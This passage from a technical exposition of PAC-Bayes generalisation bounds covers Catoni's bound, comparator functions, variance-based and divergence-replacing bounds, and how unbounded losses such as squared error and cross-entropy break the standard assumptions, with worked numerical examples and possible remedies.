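Catoni had used an approximation in earlier versions of his work and found that the exact formula made the results both simpler and tighter. With β = λ/n fixed in advance, the usual change of measure and Markov's inequality then give, for every Q at once,

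R(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −β r(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−β) ).

This bound has no ln(2√n) term, but it requires a choice of β. In the example, the best β for a training error of 0.30 is about 0.31, which gives a bound of 0.368, slightly better than the Langford–Seeger bound. If the training error is zero instead, the same β gives 0.038, compared with 0.011 for Langford–Seeger. With β = 1, the bound is 0.422 for a training error of 0.30 and 0.016 for a training error of zero.

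Catoni's remedy is a union bound over the values λ = α^k for k = 0, 1, 2, …, where α > 1 and α^k gets a share 1/((k+1)(k+2)) of δ. With α = 2, the best of these values gives a bound of 0.372 at a training error of 0.30, slightly looser than the Langford–Seeger bound. For posteriors with no training errors, Catoni proved that the population risk is at most 1 − exp(−(KL + ln(1/δ))/n), which is 0.0102 in the example.

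He also derived an explicit formula that removes λ but multiplies the KL divergence by α. Maurer pointed out that such bounds are weaker than his own whenever the KL divergence grows faster than ln n, which he regarded as the usual case in machine learning.

### The general theorem

These bounds differ mainly in how they compare the training loss with the population risk. Pascal Germain and colleagues in 2009, and Luc Bégin and colleagues in 2016, turned that choice into a free parameter. Let Δ(q, p) be any convex function of two numbers between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

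Δ( r(Q), R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln( I/δ ) ) / n,

where I is the largest value, over all error rates p from 0 to 1, of the average of exp(nΔ(k/n, p)) when k is the number of errors in n examples. The choices of Δ below recover the earlier bounds.

| Δ(q, p) | Size of I | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| (λ/n)(p − q) | at most exp(λ²/(8n)) | fixed-λ bound |
| 2(p − q)² | at most 2√n | McAllester's square root |
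| kl(q, p) | at most 2√n | Langford–Seeger |
| −ln(1 − (1 − e^(−β))p) − βq | exactly 1 | Catoni |

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues proved in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) that no choice of Δ can give a tighter bound than the Langford–Seeger formula with the ln(2√n) term deleted. For a fixed p, let aq + b be the tangent line to Δ(q, p) at the observed training loss. Because Δ is convex, it never falls below this line, so I is at least the average of exp(n(ak/n + b)), which is exp(nb)(1 − p + pe^a)^n. Subtracting (ln I)/n from Δ at the observed q therefore leaves at most aq − ln(1 − p + pe^a), whose largest value over all a is kl(q, p).

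Langford conjectured in 2002 that the ln(2√n) term could be removed, but nobody has proved that the formula without it is a valid bound. That formula equals Catoni's bound with the best β for the observed data, and choosing β from the data requires a correction. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) extended the argument to other kinds of loss, which have different best comparison functions.

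In the example, deleting the term would lower the bound only from 0.370 to 0.368 at a training error of 0.30, and from 0.0108 to 0.0102 at a training error of zero. The term matters more for small samples. With 30 examples, a KL divergence of 1, a training error of 2% and δ = 0.1, deleting it would lower the Langford–Seeger bound from 0.232 to 0.161.

Foong and colleagues used a neural network to search for the best Δ on small samples from artificial classification tasks. The resulting bound was almost identical to the best Catoni bound. A test-set bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was tighter than any PAC-Bayes bound they tried. But the predictor trained on that 40% had about twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes predictor, which learned from all the data.

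### Using the variance of the loss

For losses that take only the values 0 and 1, the training error determines the variance. But a capped cross-entropy might be close to 0.3 on every example, and so have almost no variance, and the Langford–Seeger bound would still give the same value as for a 0–1 loss with a 30% error rate. Variance-based bounds are tighter in such cases.

For a single fixed model, Seldin's textbook gives an inequality by Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil. With probability at least 1 − δ,

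R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( 2v ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where v is the variance of the losses in the sample. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a variance of 0.01, the margin is 0.0036, against 0.0122 from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality. With a variance of 0.21, as for error counting at 30%, it is 0.0133, so the inequality is then slightly worse than Hoeffding's.

The PAC-Bayes versions replace ln(2/δ) with the KL divergence plus a logarithm. Their general form, as set out in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (2026), is

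R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( 2V(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) + c(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n,

where V is the sample variance averaged over Q and c is a constant. In the example, a variance of 0.01 makes the square root 0.014, and the last term is c times 0.010. The Langford–Seeger margin at a training loss of 0.30 is 0.070. Because V is at most r(Q) for losses between 0 and 1, a low training loss also makes the square root small. Tolstikhin and Seldin proved a bound of this type in 2013, and Zakaria Mhammedi and colleagues improved it in 2019.

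A related idea instead bounds how much worse the learner is than the best model, and gives a 1/n rate even when the best model makes many errors. Noisy labels affect both models on the same examples, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) states the required Bernstein condition, which is that the variance of the difference in loss is at most a constant times its mean. This is an assumption about the data distribution, whereas the bounds above hold for i.i.d. data from any distribution.

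### Replacing the KL divergence

A small part of the posterior can make the KL divergence large. Suppose Q equals the prior except that it moves 1% of its probability to one model with prior probability exp(−1,000,000). The KL divergence is about 10,000, and with 10,000 examples McAllester's margin is 0.71. Yet the 1% that moved can raise the gap by at most 0.01.

*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that takes account of this. Up to logarithmic factors, it multiplies the KL divergence by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any set of models and so never exceeds 1. Here the distance is 0.01, and the paper's explicit bound gives a margin of 0.25. The gain disappears when Q and P barely overlap, as with the Gaussian pair above whose KL divergence is 5,000.

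More recent bounds use other divergences. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses the Rényi, Hellinger and chi-squared divergences, which average powers of the density ratio instead of its logarithm, and obtains tighter bounds in some special cases. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) uses a similar power divergence and keeps the 1/√n rate.

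Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, split the data into blocks and use a divergence that measures how far each block alone moves the learner's output, averaged over the other blocks. Their test case is a learner that outputs the mean of its data. The ordinary KL divergence is infinite for this learner, since Q puts all its probability on one number. But a single block leaves the overall mean uncertain, so its divergence can be finite.

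The resulting bound covers only the average gap over samples, and computing it requires some knowledge of the data distribution. Frey and colleagues proved that in general no high-probability version shrinks as fast. Even where the average bound shrinks like 1/√n, a high-probability bound that depends on δ only through ln(1/δ) cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than 1/ln n.

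## Why must the loss be bounded?

Every bound above assumes that the loss never exceeds a constant C known in advance, which rules out squared error and cross-entropy. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) also lists absolute error and the Huber loss, a mixture of squared and absolute error, as unbounded. With an unbounded loss, a single model can have a large risk that almost never shows up in the sample. Separately, a prior can include models so bad that the exponential moment is infinite.

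### Four conditions on a loss

The word "unbounded" covers several different problems, so it helps to separate four conditions:

- **Finite at every point.** The loss of each model on each example is some finite number.
- **Finite mean.** Each model has a finite population risk.
- **Finite exponential moment.** The average of exp(λ × generalisation gap), over samples and over models drawn from the prior, is finite for the λ in use.
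- **Bounded.** One constant C, fixed before the data arrive, limits the loss of every model on every example.

A bounded loss meets all four, but the weaker conditions do not imply the stronger ones. If a model always predicts 0 and the true value exceeds t with probability 1/t for every t above 1, each squared error is finite but their mean is infinite. A loss can also have a finite mean but an infinite exponential moment, as in the Gaussian prior example below. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) calls a loss heavy-tailed if some power of it has a finite mean but its exponential moment is infinite.

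| Loss | Finite at every point | Finite mean | Finite exponential moment | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error count | yes | yes | yes | yes, C = 1 |
| Squared error | yes | if the errors have finite variance and mean | depends on the prior, the data and λ | only if predictions and true values stay in a fixed range |
| Cross-entropy | unless the true answer gets probability 0 | depends on the model and the data | depends on the prior, the data and λ | only if the true answer's probability stays above a fixed floor |

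For continuous quantities, cross-entropy uses a probability density. A density can exceed 1, and the loss is then negative. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) note in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that this loss can take any value on the real line.

The exponential moment is large only when the training loss is misleadingly low. If the loss is never negative, the gap is at most R(h), so for a single model the moment is at most exp(λR(h)), which is finite whenever the risk is. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) points out that most machine-learning losses are non-negative, and it requires a limit only for the direction in which the training loss is too low. But the limit exp(λR(h)) is no use in practice because it contains the unknown risk.

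### A rare, very large loss

If a single model is fixed in advance, selection plays no role. If its loss is a million with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, its population risk is 1.

The chance that 10,000 examples all have a loss of 0 is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. In nearly all the remaining samples, exactly one example has the large loss, and the training loss is 100. The training loss averages to the true loss of 1 across samples, but it is not close to 1 in any of them.

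The problem is not visible in the sample. Ten thousand zeros have a variance of zero, so the usual interval of two standard errors on either side of the mean has zero width. Wrongly applying McAllester's bound with C = 1 would give an upper limit of 0.020 on the risk. The exponential moment is finite, but at λ = 100 it is about exp(99.99), which adds 99.99/100 = 0.9999 to the fixed-λ bound, nearly the whole risk.

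Raising the rare value can make the hidden risk arbitrarily large. If the value is a billion instead of a million, the risk is 1,000, and the chance of seeing only zeros is still 99%. Suppose a formula gives a finite upper limit B on the risk when the sample is 10,000 zeros. If the rare value is 2B million, the risk is 2B, and the formula fails on 99% of samples. A formula valid for every distribution must therefore give an infinite limit.

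More data doesn't remove the problem. With three million examples there is a 95% chance of seeing the large loss at least once, but a loss of a billion with probability one in a billion would almost certainly be missed. By the law of large numbers, the training loss approaches the population risk for any one distribution with a finite mean, but no single sample size is large enough for all such distributions.

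### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved a general result of this kind in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Suppose a method computes an upper limit on the mean of a non-negative loss, and the limit holds with probability at least 95% for every distribution with a finite mean. Their result implies that the limit is then infinite in at least 95% of samples, whatever the distribution.

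The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same trick as the example:

1. Take any distribution and any number y above its mean.
2. Move a tiny fraction ε of the probability to a single value, chosen so large that the mean rises to y.
3. A sample of n examples from the new distribution contains none of the moved probability with chance at least 1 − nε, so the two distributions are almost impossible to tell apart.
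4. The limit must be at least y in 95% of samples from the new distribution, and so in at least 95% − nε of samples from the old one.

Since ε can be arbitrarily small and y arbitrarily large, the limit must be infinite in at least 95% of samples. The theorem's usual form covers quantities that are unbounded in both directions. In that case, any valid confidence set for the mean contains each number with at least the promised probability, however far that number is from the true mean.

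Collecting data adaptively does not help, because the theorem also covers procedures that keep sampling until a stopping rule is met, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. The data also cannot provide an upper limit on the variance or on the largest value that the distribution can produce. A learner therefore cannot determine C from the sample, for instance by taking the largest loss seen so far, which in the example would usually give C = 0.

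Knowing that the loss has a finite variance or a largest value is not enough either. The loss in the example has both, with a variance of 999,999. Each distribution in the argument is bounded, but no single constant bounds them all. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) concludes that mean estimation is impossible without knowing in advance an upper bound on some moment, such as the variance.

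A generalisation bound has to limit the risk from above, but limiting it from below is easier. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites the theorem as the reason why inference about a mean needs some structural restriction, and works with non-negative values that have no upper limit. Non-negativity is enough to give a lower limit on the risk. By Markov's inequality, the training loss reaches 20 times the population risk with probability at most 5%, so the risk is at least a twentieth of the training loss in at least 95% of samples.

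### A prior that includes very bad models

An unbounded loss can also cause problems through the prior, even when the data are well behaved. Suppose the correct output is always 0 and each model predicts wx, where x is the input and w is a single weight. The squared error is then w²x². Let the prior for w be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². Let m be the mean of x² under the data distribution and m̂ its sample mean. Then R(w) = w²m and r(w) = w²m̂, so the generalisation gap is w²(m − m̂).

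If a weight w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance s², the average of exp(aw²) over the prior is 1/√(1 − 2as²) when a is below 1/(2s²). Otherwise the average is infinite, because exp(aw²) grows at least as fast as the prior density shrinks.

Here a = λ(m − m̂). If x can be arbitrarily near 0, there is a positive probability that all n inputs are so small that m̂ is almost 0 and a is almost λm. So if λ exceeds 1/(2s²m), the average over the prior is infinite with positive probability, which makes the average over all samples infinite too.

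This limit on λ does not depend on n. If s and m are both 1, λ can be at most 1/2, so the bound adds at least 2(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)) to the training loss. With a KL divergence of 10 and δ = 0.05, that minimum is 26 for any n. With the same KL divergence and δ, but a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, the best λ would be about 1,020 and the term (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/λ would be 0.013.

Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, calculated the moment exactly for Gaussian inputs. In this example it is the prior average of

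exp(λw²m) / (1 + 2λw²m/n)^(n/2).

The numerator grows exponentially in w² and the denominator only as a power of w², which confirms the limit on λ. With s = m = λ = 1 and n = 10,000, this expression multiplied by the prior density stays below its value at w = 0 until w reaches about 112. The moment is therefore infinite because of weights more than 100 standard deviations from the centre of the prior, which would never be drawn in practice.

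Shalaeva and colleagues argue that the bound converges to the population risk if λ grows with n at a suitable rate. This requires a prior with thinner tails than a Gaussian, such as one confined to a finite range of weights. With such a prior, the exponential moment is finite for every λ, although the loss is still unbounded because x is unbounded.

Their paper also restates an earlier bound for squared error by Germain and colleagues, with the condition that λ is below 1/c for some c of at least 2s²m. The original bound used λ = n and required only that c be below 1, which is too weak. With s = 0.5 and m = 1, this allows c = 0.5, but the moment is infinite for any n above 2. The proof multiplies n separate averages over the prior, as if each example had its own draw of w, but all n examples share the same draw.

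### What a narrower prior costs

A narrower prior allows a larger λ. For λ = 100 and m = 1, s² must be below 0.005. A narrow prior works well if the good models lie near its centre, as in the example, where the best weight is 0. With s = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound for Q = P is only 0.033 above the training loss.

Now suppose that the correct output is w\* times x, so the learner has to move away from the centre of the prior, w = 0. The gap becomes (w − w\*)²(m − m̂), and the limit on λ is unchanged. A Gaussian posterior centred on w\* has a KL divergence of at least w\*²/(2s²). Since λ is at most 1/(2s²m), the KL term in the bound is at least w\*²m, which is the population risk of the model w = 0. So even if the learner finds the right weight, this bound cannot show that it does better than w = 0.

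A smaller s raises the limit on λ and the KL divergence in the same proportion, so it does not help. A Gaussian posterior centred halfway between 0 and w\* gives a better bound, but even this bound cannot fall below half the risk of the untrained model as n grows.

Cross-entropy grows only linearly with a model's outputs, so for a linear classifier whose inputs have a finite average size, the risk grows at most linearly with the size of the weights. A Gaussian density shrinks faster than the exponential of that risk grows, so the exponential moment is finite for every λ.

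This no longer holds for deeper networks. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Without bias terms, multiplying all the weights in L layers by t > 0 multiplies the network's outputs by t^L. If the weights misclassify some inputs but not all, there is a positive chance that the sample contains only inputs they classify correctly. As t grows, the training loss on such a sample approaches 0 while the population risk grows like t^L. The Gaussian density shrinks only like exp(−ct²) for some constant c > 0. With two layers, λ therefore has an upper limit, as it does for squared error. With three or more layers, the exponential moment is infinite for every positive λ, however narrow the prior.

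### What the constant C costs

If the loss has a known upper limit C, the bounds hold, but a large C makes them loose. Dividing the loss by C gives a loss between 0 and 1. Applying McAllester's bound to this scaled loss and multiplying the result by C makes the margin C times as large. With 50,000 examples and a KL divergence of 5,000, the margin is 0.224 × C.

Consider a model that predicts people's heights. If predictions and true heights lie between 0 and 3 metres, C is 9 square metres and the margin is 2.0 square metres. A model that is typically wrong by 7 centimetres has a mean squared error of about 0.005 square metres, so a margin of 2.0 makes the bound useless. The margin is too large because C is large relative to the typical loss. Measuring in centimetres does not change that ratio, because it multiplies both by 10,000.

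Cross-entropy has the same problem. Suppose a classifier with ten classes never gives a class a probability below one in a million. Then C is 13.8 and the margin is 3.1. The bound is vacuous, because a model that gives every class a probability of 1/10 has a loss of only 2.3. Since the margin shrinks like 1/√n, bringing it back to 0.224 would take C² times as much data, about 9.5 million examples, even if the KL divergence stayed the same.

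A large C is especially a problem for Bayes' rule, which corresponds to λ = n, because the last term of the fixed-λ bound is then C²/8 for any number of examples. This is 0.125 for C = 1 but about 24 for C = 13.8. Germain and colleagues noted that the bound therefore does not converge. Their version of the term is C²/2, four times the value given by Hoeffding's lemma. With λ = √n, the term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

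The rare-loss example shows how much the choice of bound matters when C is large. Suppose we know the loss never exceeds a million, and we observe 10,000 losses that are all zero. For a single model fixed in advance and δ = 0.05, the upper limits on the risk are as follows.

| Method | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| McAllester's square-root form | 20,400 |
| Maurer and Pontil's variance-based inequality | 861 |
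| Inverted Langford–Seeger bound | 829 |
| Lowest limit that any valid method can give | 300 |

The true risk is 1. The last row follows from considering a loss that equals a million with probability 0.0003. Its mean is 300, but it still produces 10,000 zeros about 5% of the time, so a smaller limit would fail too often for that distribution. The variance-based inequality is much tighter than McAllester's bound here because the sample variance is zero, but its last term is still proportional to C.

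### Where the assumption enters the theory

In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, Omar Rivasplata and colleagues separated the part of the argument that needs a bounded loss from the part that does not. Let f(S, h) be any function of the sample S and the model h, and let ξ be the average of exp(f(S, h)) over samples and over models drawn from the prior. For any way of choosing Q from the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ,

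E_Q[f(S, h)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(ξ/δ).

The proof uses only the change of measure, Jensen's inequality and Markov's inequality. It does not restrict the loss or require independent examples, and even the prior may depend on the sample. McAllester's bound is the special case in which f is 2n times the squared gap.

Rivasplata and colleagues stress that the three usual assumptions (a prior chosen without the data, i.i.d. examples and a bounded loss) serve only to control ξ. If ξ is infinite, the basic inequality still holds, but its right-hand side is also infinite.

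So an unbounded loss requires another way to control the exponential moment. Rivasplata and colleagues give one for linear models with squared error, which leaves out the average over samples. In the one-weight example, for a particular sample, the average over the prior is

1/√(1 − 2λs²(m − m̂)),

which is finite whenever λ(m − m̂) is below 1/(2s²). The samples that made the overall moment infinite are extremely rare. If the inputs are Gaussian, s = m = 1 and n = 10,000, then m − m̂ is below 0.023 in about 95% of samples. On those samples, λ can be as large as 21 instead of 0.5. This limit grows like √n, so the KL term does shrink as data accumulate, even though the prior is no narrower.

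In exchange, the user needs to know something about the data distribution, because the bound contains m, the mean of x², or the covariance matrix of the inputs when there are several. The bound also adds the lowest population risk that any linear model can achieve, which is zero in this example but not when the labels are noisy.

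## What can take the place of a bounded loss?

If the loss is unbounded, we can either change it so that it has an upper limit or assume something about how often large losses occur. Weaker assumptions cover more cases but give looser bounds.

Let D stand for KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ), and let the margin be the amount a bound adds to the training loss. The margins are calculated with the best value of λ, so choosing λ from the data requires a small correction. The running example has n = 50,000 training examples, a KL divergence of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, so D/n is about 0.1.

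### Changing the loss

McAllester's tutorial suggests replacing the loss ℓ with min(ℓ, C) for a threshold C. Every bound for bounded losses then applies, with no new assumption about the data.

But the guarantee covers only the clipped loss. The true risk exceeds the clipped risk by the average of max(ℓ − C, 0), the part of the loss above the threshold, which the bound does not limit. In the rare-loss example from the previous section, clipping at 10 lowers the risk from 1 to 0.00001.

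Clipping does less harm if the aim is to bound the error rate. A classifier that picks the wrong class gives the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2 nats, or one bit. If we measure cross-entropy in bits and clip it at 1 or more, the clipped loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example and at least 0 on the rest. An upper bound on the clipped risk is then also an upper bound on the error rate.

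A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary, and the probabilities it assigns matter in themselves. Clipping its cross-entropy at C is the same as raising every probability below exp(−C) to that value. The probabilities can then add up to more than 1, so they have to be divided by their sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and C = 13.1, the sum is at most about 1.1, and the division adds at most 0.1 to the loss. Adding 0.1 to a bound on the original model's clipped loss therefore gives a bound on the ordinary cross-entropy of the model with the adjusted probabilities.

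Mixing the predictions with a uniform distribution also puts a floor under the probabilities. With 10% mixing and a 50,000-token vocabulary, each token gets 0.9 times its original probability plus 0.1/50,000. No token's probability is below one in 500,000, so the cross-entropy never exceeds ln(500,000), about 13.1. Mixing can raise the loss on a token by at most ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, and it lowers the loss wherever the model gave the correct token a probability below 1/50,000. Alquier notes that Seldin and Naftali Tishby used smoothing in 2010 to limit the logarithmic loss in density estimation.

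A smaller mixing share adds less to the loss but raises its upper limit. At 1%, the limit is 15.4 and mixing adds at most 0.010. Let m be the margin for a loss between 0 and 1, and V the size of the vocabulary. A mixing share α adds at most −ln(1 − α) to the loss and makes the margin about m · ln(V(1 − α)/α). The sum of these two terms is smallest at α = m, so the best share by this worst-case measure is 22% in the running example and 1% if m is 0.01.

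The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. If the original model gives the correct token a probability of 10^(−30), its loss is 69, while the smoothed model's is 13.1. About one in ten tokens generated by the smoothed model would be uniformly random, so few people would want to use it for writing.

One can also restrict the prior. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* gives zero prior probability to every model whose negative log-likelihood can leave a fixed interval. The posterior must also give these models zero probability, or the KL divergence is infinite. If each model predicts a Gaussian with a fixed variance and the true values can be arbitrarily large, this restriction excludes every model, because every model's loss is unbounded.

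An early extension beyond error counting limits the model's output instead. *A PAC-Bayes Risk Bound for General Loss Functions* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2006) studies weighted votes of classifiers, whose output lies between −1 and 1, so even an exponential loss is bounded. The paper expands the loss as a power series in the share of classifiers that are wrong, which turns it into an error count for products of classifiers, and then applies a Langford–Seeger bound. This conversion multiplies any looseness in that bound by one factor and the KL divergence by another. For an exponential loss with steepness β = ln 2, these factors are 1 and 1.4, but for β = 4 they are 54 and 4.1. In experiments with AdaBoost, a method that builds such votes, the bound had nearly the same shape as the test loss but was tight only for small β.

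### Assuming light tails

If the loss itself has to stay unbounded, the strongest common assumption is that it is sub-Gaussian. This means that for some constant s, every model h and every t,

E[ exp( t(R(h) − ℓ) ) ] ≤ exp(t²s²/2).

A Gaussian loss with variance s² satisfies this with equality, and Hoeffding's lemma shows that a loss between 0 and C satisfies it with s = C/2. The rest of the proof of McAllester's bound needs no change. With n independent examples, the exponential moment is at most exp(λ²s²/(2n)), which gives

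R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + D/λ + λs²/(2n).

The best λ makes the margin s√(2D/n), or 0.45s in the running example. The largest possible loss no longer appears in the bound.

Squared errors and exponentially distributed losses have heavier upper tails than a Gaussian. The sub-gamma condition allows for them by replacing t²s²/2 with t²s²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c. The margin becomes

s√(2D/n) + cD/n.

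The second term shrinks like 1/n if the KL divergence stays the same, so with enough data the bound is almost as good as the one for a sub-Gaussian loss. Alquier describes sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma losses as "almost" bounded, because very large values are so unlikely that nearly the same inequalities hold.

Finding s and c is difficult. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* gives a lower limit on s² that grows with the number of inputs, the squared length of the true weight vector and the noise variance. A learner knows neither the true weights nor the noise variance. The condition must also hold for each model separately, not just on average over the prior.

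Allowing unbounded data can loosen a bound only slightly when the tails are light. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth, 2026) bounds the generalisation gap for models of physical systems that learn from a single time series of length N. With bounded noise, the bound shrinks like 1/√N. With sub-Gaussian noise, it is larger by a factor of ln N for losses that grow at most linearly with the error, and by a factor of (ln N)^1.5 for squared error.

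Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, proved a general bound that includes these cases. Let ψ_h(t) be the logarithm of E[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ))], so that a sub-Gaussian loss has ψ_h(t) ≤ t²s²/2. For one fixed model, Chernoff's inequality limits the chance of a gap of at least a to exp(−nψ\*_h(a)), where ψ\*_h(a) is the largest value of ta − ψ_h(t) over all t ≥ 0. The proof then has three steps:

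1. For any model, the chance that nψ\*_h(gap) reaches a value x is at most exp(−x). The average of exp((n − 1)ψ\*_h(gap)) over samples is therefore at most n.
2. The change of measure and Markov's inequality show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of (n − 1)ψ\*_h(gap) over Q is at most KL(Q||P) + ln(n/δ) for every Q.
3. By definition, ψ\*_h(gap) is at least t × gap − ψ_h(t) for every t.

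Putting these together gives, for every Q and every t > 0 at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (1/t) · ( (KL(Q||P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1) + E_Q[ψ_h(t)] ).

Here t corresponds to λ/n, and the learner may choose it after seeing the data. Allowing this adds ln n to the numerator, which in the running example raises it by 10.8 from about 5,003. For error counting, the result is a slightly looser version of the Langford–Seeger bound. However, ψ_h depends on the unknown data distribution, so a computable bound still requires an assumption that limits ψ_h.

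### Letting the limit vary between models

A single s for all models must be large enough for the model that needs the largest value. Casado and colleagues trained the same image classifier, InceptionV3, on CIFAR10 in several ways and measured how much its cross-entropy varied between images. The variance was 3.58 after ordinary training, 2.21 with a penalty on large weights, 12.6 after training on random labels and 0 with all weights set to zero. Since s² is never smaller than the variance, a common s² must be at least 12.6. This makes the margin for the penalised network at least 2.4 times the margin calculated from its own variance.

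Haddouche and colleagues relaxed the condition in *PAC-Bayes unleashed* (2021) by giving each model its own range. Suppose the loss of model h always lies between 0 and B(h), although B(h) has no upper limit across models. Hoeffding's lemma applies to each model separately, and the bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + ( D + ln E_P[ exp(λ²B(h)²/(8n)) ] ) / λ.

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* uses the same idea. It assumes the inputs lie in a bounded region, so each model's loss has its own upper bound.

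The new term can be negligible or infinite. Suppose each model predicts wx, the correct output is always 0, x lies between −1 and 1, and the prior for w is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Absolute error has range |w|, so the term depends on the average of exp(λ²w²/(8n)) over the prior. This average is finite for λ below 2√n, and its logarithm is only 0.14 when n = 10,000 and λ = 100. Squared error has range w², and the average of exp(λ²w⁴/(8n)) is infinite for every positive λ because w⁴ grows faster than the w² in the exponent of the Gaussian density. For squared error, this bound therefore needs a prior with thinner tails.

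Casado and colleagues point out another limitation: the range affects only an average over the prior, which is the same for every Q, so it cannot steer the learner towards better posteriors. Their own bound uses an average over the posterior. If model h is sub-Gaussian with its own constant s(h), the margin is

√( 2 E_Q[s(h)²] · (KL(Q||P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1) ).

Very bad models in the prior then matter only as far as Q gives them probability. In the squared-error example, s(h) is w²/2, so any Gaussian posterior gives a finite margin. The posterior that minimises the bound for a fixed t is proportional to

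P(h) · exp( −(n − 1)(t·r(h) + ψ_h(t)) ),

with ψ_h replaced by its assumed upper limit in practice. Compared with the Gibbs posterior, it also penalises models whose losses vary a lot between examples.

This penalty can take the form of ordinary weight decay. If the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance in weight space, and the all-zero network has the same loss on every example, then the losses of a network with weights w lie within G‖w‖ of that value. Hoeffding's lemma gives s(h) = G‖w‖, so the penalty is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. But the loss of a ReLU network with two or more layers can grow faster than linearly when all its weights grow, so no finite G exists for such networks unless the weights are restricted to a bounded region.

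A second version uses the input gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when the input changes slightly. It relies on a log-Sobolev inequality, which uses the average squared gradient of a function of random data to limit how much the function fluctuates. Casado and colleagues assume that ψ_h(t) is at most a constant times t² times the average squared input gradient. This holds for Gaussian data, for example. Their bound supports a known training method that penalises large input gradients.

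Gat, Adi and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Gradient Norm in PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2022), had earlier replaced the upper limit on the loss with limits on two averages. They assume that every model has an average loss of at most b and an average squared input gradient of at most g. The inputs of each class must also follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², and the average of exp(−αℓ) must be the same for every class and every model. Their bound is the sub-Gaussian one with

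s² = e^b · g · σ².

The factor e^b is about 10 when b is 2.3, the cross-entropy loss of a uniform prediction over ten classes, and about 22,000 when b is 10.

With a Gaussian prior over all the weights of a network, no finite b exists, since models with huge weights can have arbitrarily large risks. Gat and colleagues call the result "more theoretical than practical" for this reason, and give a second version in which b and g depend on the model. This version contains the prior average of an exponential whose exponent is proportional to exp(R(h)). Even for a linear classifier, whose risk grows only linearly with the weights, this exponential grows faster than a Gaussian density shrinks, so the average is infinite. In their experiments with small networks on MNIST, the corresponding term was at most about 0.04 for λ up to 60,000. An estimate from a limited sample of weights from the prior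 would miss the extremely rare weights that make the exact average infinite.

Limiting λ in proportion to √n avoids the problem for linear classifiers. The prior term is then at most 0.144 for each weight, which adds at most about 1,130 to D for ten classes and 784 pixels.

### Assuming only a few finite moments

For heavy-tailed losses, Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj showed in 2018 that a finite variance is enough for a bound, provided that the KL divergence gives way to the chi-square divergence χ², the prior average of (Q(h)/P(h))² minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

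R(Q) − r(Q) ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √( E_P[(R(h) − r(h))²] ).

If the loss of every model has variance at most κ, the expected squared gap over samples is at most κ/n. Markov's inequality then gives a margin of √(κ(1 + χ²)/(nδ)).

This assumption is weak, but the resulting bound is very loose. The margin depends on 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ), so δ = 0.000001 puts a factor of a million under the square root, whereas ln(1/δ) would be about 14. The margin also grows with 1 + χ², which is always at least exp(KL(Q||P)). With 50,000 examples, κ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of only 10, the margin is at least 3.0, compared with 0.023 for a sub-Gaussian loss with s = 1. Alquier reports that later work by Yuki Ohnishi and Jean Honorio greatly improved the dependence on δ.

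Another approach is to clip the loss at a threshold C and also bound the average of the excess, max(ℓ − C, 0). If the average of ℓ^p is at most M_p for some p above 1, the average excess is at most M_p/C^(p−1), because a loss ℓ above C is at most ℓ^p/C^(p−1). Alquier used this approach in his 2006 thesis with C = n/λ, which usually grows like √n.

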